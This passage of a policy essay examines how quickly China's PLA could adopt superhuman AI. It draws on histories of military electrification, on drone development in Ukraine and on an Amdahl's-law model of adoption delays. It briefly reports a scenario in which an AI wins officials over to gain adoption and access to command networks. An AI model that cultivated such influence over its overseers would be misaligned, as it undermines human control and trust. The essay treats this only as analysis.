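Ding and Dafoe present the submarine as a narrower technology that armed forces adopted faster than electricity. But by these dates, submarines took 13 years to go from the first modern boat to widespread use, and radio, a single use of electricity, took 14 years on British warships. Electricity looks much slower mainly because it had so many military uses, which arrived one after another for decades. For a single use of AI, 14 years is therefore a better comparison than the decades the whole transformation took, though it is still far longer than any delay in the scenarios.

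The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. The main obstacle was resistance from senior officers, not the equipment. Captains had been masters of their ships at sea, and radio let officials on land interfere. Full integration required the First World War, several acts of Congress and executive orders from President Wilson. This delay belongs to the permission stage, and a better radio might have lengthened it by letting officials interfere more.

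People also misjudged what electricity would be good for. Magazines predicted rays that would destroy armies, and Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding finds that electricity changed armed forces mostly through communication, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same pattern, it may matter more in the PLA's warehouses and staff offices than in the drone swarms described in the scenarios, and those are also easier places to start using it.

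The history is less discouraging for China in that China has a large AI industry. Before the First World War, Russia's armed forces promoted electrification energetically, sponsoring research and training scientists, but Russia had a weak electrical industry and too few engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could learn its marching orders from its radio messages. Ding and Dafoe conclude that armed forces need a broad base of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant ones. In this respect China looks more like Britain than Russia, although Chinese companies have been slow to use the cloud.

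Ding and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that if AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They also noted evidence that such lags have become shorter. One historical case can't support a date that precise, especially since AI can do some of the work of installing itself. The electricity case is better evidence that a useful technology and a willing government aren't enough for fast adoption.

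### The source of "weeks, not years"

Ding objected in May 2026 that Anthropic's claim about fielding new AI in "weeks, not years" contradicts the history of general-purpose technologies. Ding also noted that the claim's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine.

That discussion is almost certainly the May event transcribed in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), judging by how closely the transcript's wording matches Ding's description. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian unmanned systems, said there that the research, development, testing and evaluation cycle for such systems had shrunk from years to "weeks, and at most several months", but Anthropic's version omits "at most several months".

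It also applies Bendett's remark to a different subject. He was describing how quickly developers in Russia and Ukraine produce and improve drones, most of them cheap. A typical Ukrainian first-person-view drone costs $200 to $1,000, and its users can turn it into a bomber or a radio relay by attaching different equipment. Both armies already have operators, workshops and tactics for these drones, so a new version fits into an existing system. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a similar process for Russia's long-range attack drones. Engineers modify them in weeks, test the changes in combat and standardize those that work.

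Even this speed took years of fighting to reach. According to The Strategist, new battlefield technologies in Ukraine lasted about seven months in 2022 before something replaced them, but only four to six weeks by early 2025. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* finds that Ukraine's government also rewrote its rules, cutting the time for approval and contracts from years to months, or to weeks for unmanned systems.

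In the war in Ukraine, both armies could improve a drone within weeks but were much slower to reorganize. Ukraine launched a separate force for unmanned systems in 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion, and Russia planned to set up its own in the autumn of 2025. After three years, neither side had fully solved the basic integration problem of getting units in the same army to tell each other where they were flying drones, so units were still shooting down their own army's drones.

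The AI in these drones had a modest role too. At the same event, CSIS's Kateryna Bondar explained that its main purpose was to overcome jamming, for example by keeping a drone on target after it loses its signal. This was hard to do, so developers also tried the much simpler solution of connecting the drone to its operator with a long fibre-optic cable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets. AI has improved much since then, but Anthropic can't use this war as an example of an army fielding advanced AI in weeks.

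The PLA also isn't fighting a war. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article on military AI procurement, treats Ukraine as a distinct wartime system rather than a general model. Ukrainian developers find out within days whether a change works because the Russians try to defeat it, while Chinese developers have to wait for an exercise, where the opponents may be less inventive. The article therefore supports "weeks" for improving a weapon that an army at war already uses, not for introducing a new capability in a peacetime army.

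### Why superhuman AI might be different

There is a good argument that superhuman AI would shorten the delays seen in this history, because it could help with its own adoption. With earlier technologies, people had to redesign factories around generators and train radio operators. A superhuman AI could study two services' databases, write software to connect them, test it overnight, draft the manual and tutor every officer individually. It could also help an army that is bad at reorganizing to plan the changes, and plan the factories that make the new equipment.

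Ding concedes that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it improves itself. But Ding points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to change how they worked. Their main job became designing the environment in which AI agents wrote code, setting the agents' goals and building feedback loops to monitor them. For a time they also spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Ding expects such changes to take much longer across a whole economy or military.

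A reader commented under the article that Ding, apart from one sentence, dismisses the possibility that AI will improve massively in a short time. The criticism is fair. The Friday cleaning was a fault of particular models and evidently didn't last. The change in the engineers' jobs is the stronger part of Ding's example, because a more capable AI would change people's jobs even more. For example, once an AI can write better plans than staff officers can, an army would have to decide what work those officers should do.

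The reply is most convincing for factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a modern car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and they imagine an AI guiding construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Ding and Dafoe report that Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and that four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. A superhuman planner could plausibly expand production faster than human managers did then.

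But aircraft radio, which Ding and Dafoe also studied, took much longer. Air forces first fitted it in 1916 to 1918, when it worked badly, and Germany didn't give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The comparison is imperfect, because the intervening years were mostly peaceful and the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force for much of that time. Still, a country can build thousands of aircraft long before their crews can communicate reliably by radio.

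*AI 2027* itself includes bottlenecks that intelligence doesn't remove. In September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough computing power to run their experiments. In 2028, new medicines arrive every week and pass through the American drug regulator faster than ever before, but the regulator is still "excruciatingly slow". The PLA has similar bottlenecks. An exercise at sea is an experiment that needs real ships and takes days or weeks, and a Party committee has to give its approval, much as a regulator does.

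Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. This distinction is useful for militaries because engineers can test whether software converts a ship's position correctly, but nobody can test in peacetime whether a theatre commander should let the software choose targets in a war. Even if a superhuman AI were excellent at both tasks, officers would have much less evidence about its performance on the second.

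A race could make people decide faster, as the First World War did with the US Navy's radios. Fear of the other side could lead Beijing to waive reviews, accept unreliable systems and promote officers who cooperate. It is uncertain how much a race would speed up decisions without a war. The US Navy resisted radio through 15 years of naval rivalry, and Ukraine's procurement reforms came after the full-scale invasion. A government that believed a rival's AI could soon disarm it might feel more pressure than the US Navy or Ukraine did before the fighting started.

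### A formula for the disagreement

The disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let f be the share of the adoption delay that AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster it makes that share. Then:

New delay = old delay × (1 − f + f/s)

The term 1 − f is the part of the delay that AI does not shorten, and f/s is what remains of the part it does. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on extra processors.

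Suppose the PLA would need 60 months to adopt a demanding use of AI, such as joint targeting, without help from superhuman AI. All the inputs here are illustrative.

| Share AI can speed up (f) | Speed-up (s) | Time left in the untouched part | Time left in the faster part | New delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 times | 24 months | 3.6 months | About 28 months |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 6 months | 5.4 months | About 11 months |
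| 0.99 | 100 times | 0.6 months | 0.6 months | About five weeks |

Two people who agree completely about how intelligent the AI will be could still disagree about whether to expect the first result or the last. If f is 0.6, even an infinitely fast AI leaves a delay of 24 months, because that time goes to things the AI can't do. A better model shortens the delay a lot only if nearly all of the delay is work the AI can do.

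The formula can also be used to calculate how much of the delay AI would have to speed up to match the scenarios. With a 100-fold speed-up, AI would have to speed up 81% of the 60-month delay to cut it to a year, 94% to cut it to four months, and more than 99% to cut it to one month. With a tenfold speed-up, it would have to speed up 89% to cut the delay to a year. Four months and one month would be impossible, because speeding up the entire delay tenfold would still leave six months.

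These demands are much lower for simple uses. If a cyber unit would need three months to adopt a new model without AI's help, then f = 0.6 and s = 10 cut the delay to about six weeks. That would fit Anthropic's "weeks", although AI helps no more here than in the first row of the table.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, so it overstates the benefit of speeding up a step that already overlaps with a slower one. It also leaves out new work that the AI creates, such as checking a model for hidden flaws before connecting it to weapons. But the PLA can start on the 60 months of work before superhuman AI arrives, and any data links it installs or rules it agrees on by then shorten the time that remains.

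A shorter delay also doesn't guarantee that units have more up-to-date AI. If AI improves ten times as fast as before, an 11-month delay leaves units as far behind the laboratory as a delay of more than nine years would have at the old pace. OpenAI raises this problem in a paper on international security, imagining that military science advances by a century's worth every decade. At that pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, science would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the time the submarine retired. OpenAI warns that no existing structures or organizational culture prepare anyone for such rapid change.

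### Which stages AI could speed up

The value of f differs greatly between the four stages of adoption, so the next table divides the same 60 months among them. It assumes AI makes part of each stage ten times faster. The numbers are again illustrative, but the order of the shares follows from the kind of work in each stage.

| Stage | Delay without AI's help | Share AI can speed up | Delay with AI's help | What remains slow |
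|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 2 months | 50% | 1.1 months | Getting the developer's agreement and moving the model onto a closed network |
| Purchase and installation | 10 months | 60% | 4.6 months | Budgets and deliveries of chips |
| Integration | 30 months | 80% | 8.4 months | Fitting equipment to ships and aircraft, and exercises |
| Permission | 18 months | 30% | 13.1 months | Political approval and officers' trust |
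| Total | 60 months | 61% | 27.2 months | |

Transferring open-weight models already takes little time, so superhuman AI can't save much there. It could write and compare bids within hours during the purchase stage, and it could run the installation. But it couldn't deliver more chips than factories produce, at least until AI has built more factories.

Superhuman AI could speed up integration the most, because much of the work is converting data, writing software and finding errors, which AI can do and engineers can check. The PLA's lack of data standards might matter less if an AI could translate between every pair of systems. But a patrol ship with no working data link still couldn't transmit data until someone installed one in port. AI could also rehearse a joint operation thousands of times in simulation, but the PLA would need real exercises to find out whether the simulation was accurate,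 particularly if it relied on false reports from units.

In this example, the permission stage takes up 30% of the original delay and 48% of the shortened one. AI can draft rules of engagement and compile test results quickly, but leaders still have to decide whom to believe, though they might do so quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe an AI that wins officials over by being useful, and think their scenario would work even if the AI were no more persuasive than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. If AI could speed up 90% of the permission stage instead of 30%, the total delay would fall from 27 months to about 17.

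An AI can't reorganize the PLA's command networks until it has access to them, so the Party has to grant some of that access before it can get most of the AI's help with integration. A cautious leader could first let the AI work with copies of the data on a test network, which would be safer but slower. Skipping this step would mean trusting a new AI with the command system before seeing how it behaves.

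### American forces would get the same help

A superhuman AI could do anything for the Pentagon's databases and training courses that it could do for the PLA's. In Ukraine, both armies learned to develop drones in weeks and copied each other's successful designs, so neither kept an advantage for long. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in 2025 that it had delivered more than a million drones to its units since January. But Defense One's *Ukraine’s milestone shows drones prevent defeat, but don’t secure victory* (2025) cautioned that faster innovation and deployment might not bring gains on the battlefield.

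Equal help would shrink the fielding gap. Suppose China's models are three months behind, the PLA would need 60 months to adopt a capability without AI's help, and American forces would need 48. The gap is 3 + (60 − 48) = 15 months. If AI speeds up 90% of the delay tenfold for both, the PLA needs 11.4 months and American forces need 9.1:

Fielding gap = 3 + (11.4 − 9.1) = 5.3 months

If AI removes most of the adoption delay for everyone, the lag in models makes up more than half of the remaining gap, up from a fifth of the original one. The laboratories then matter more again, as Aschenbrenner assumed.

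China could still field the capability first if AI could speed up less of the American delay. If that share were only 70%, American forces would need 17.8 months, and China would field it about three months earlier. Congress, contract disputes and legal reviews might keep AI from speeding up more. Party committees, vacant commands and distrust between headquarters might also limit how much AI could speed up the PLA, which would widen any American lead.

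AI could also speed up adoption less in the PLA than in the Pentagon, because AI that writes software and trains staff needs chips to run on. In *AI 2027*, China has far fewer chips than American companies, so the PLA might have fewer copies of the AI working on adoption than the Pentagon does.
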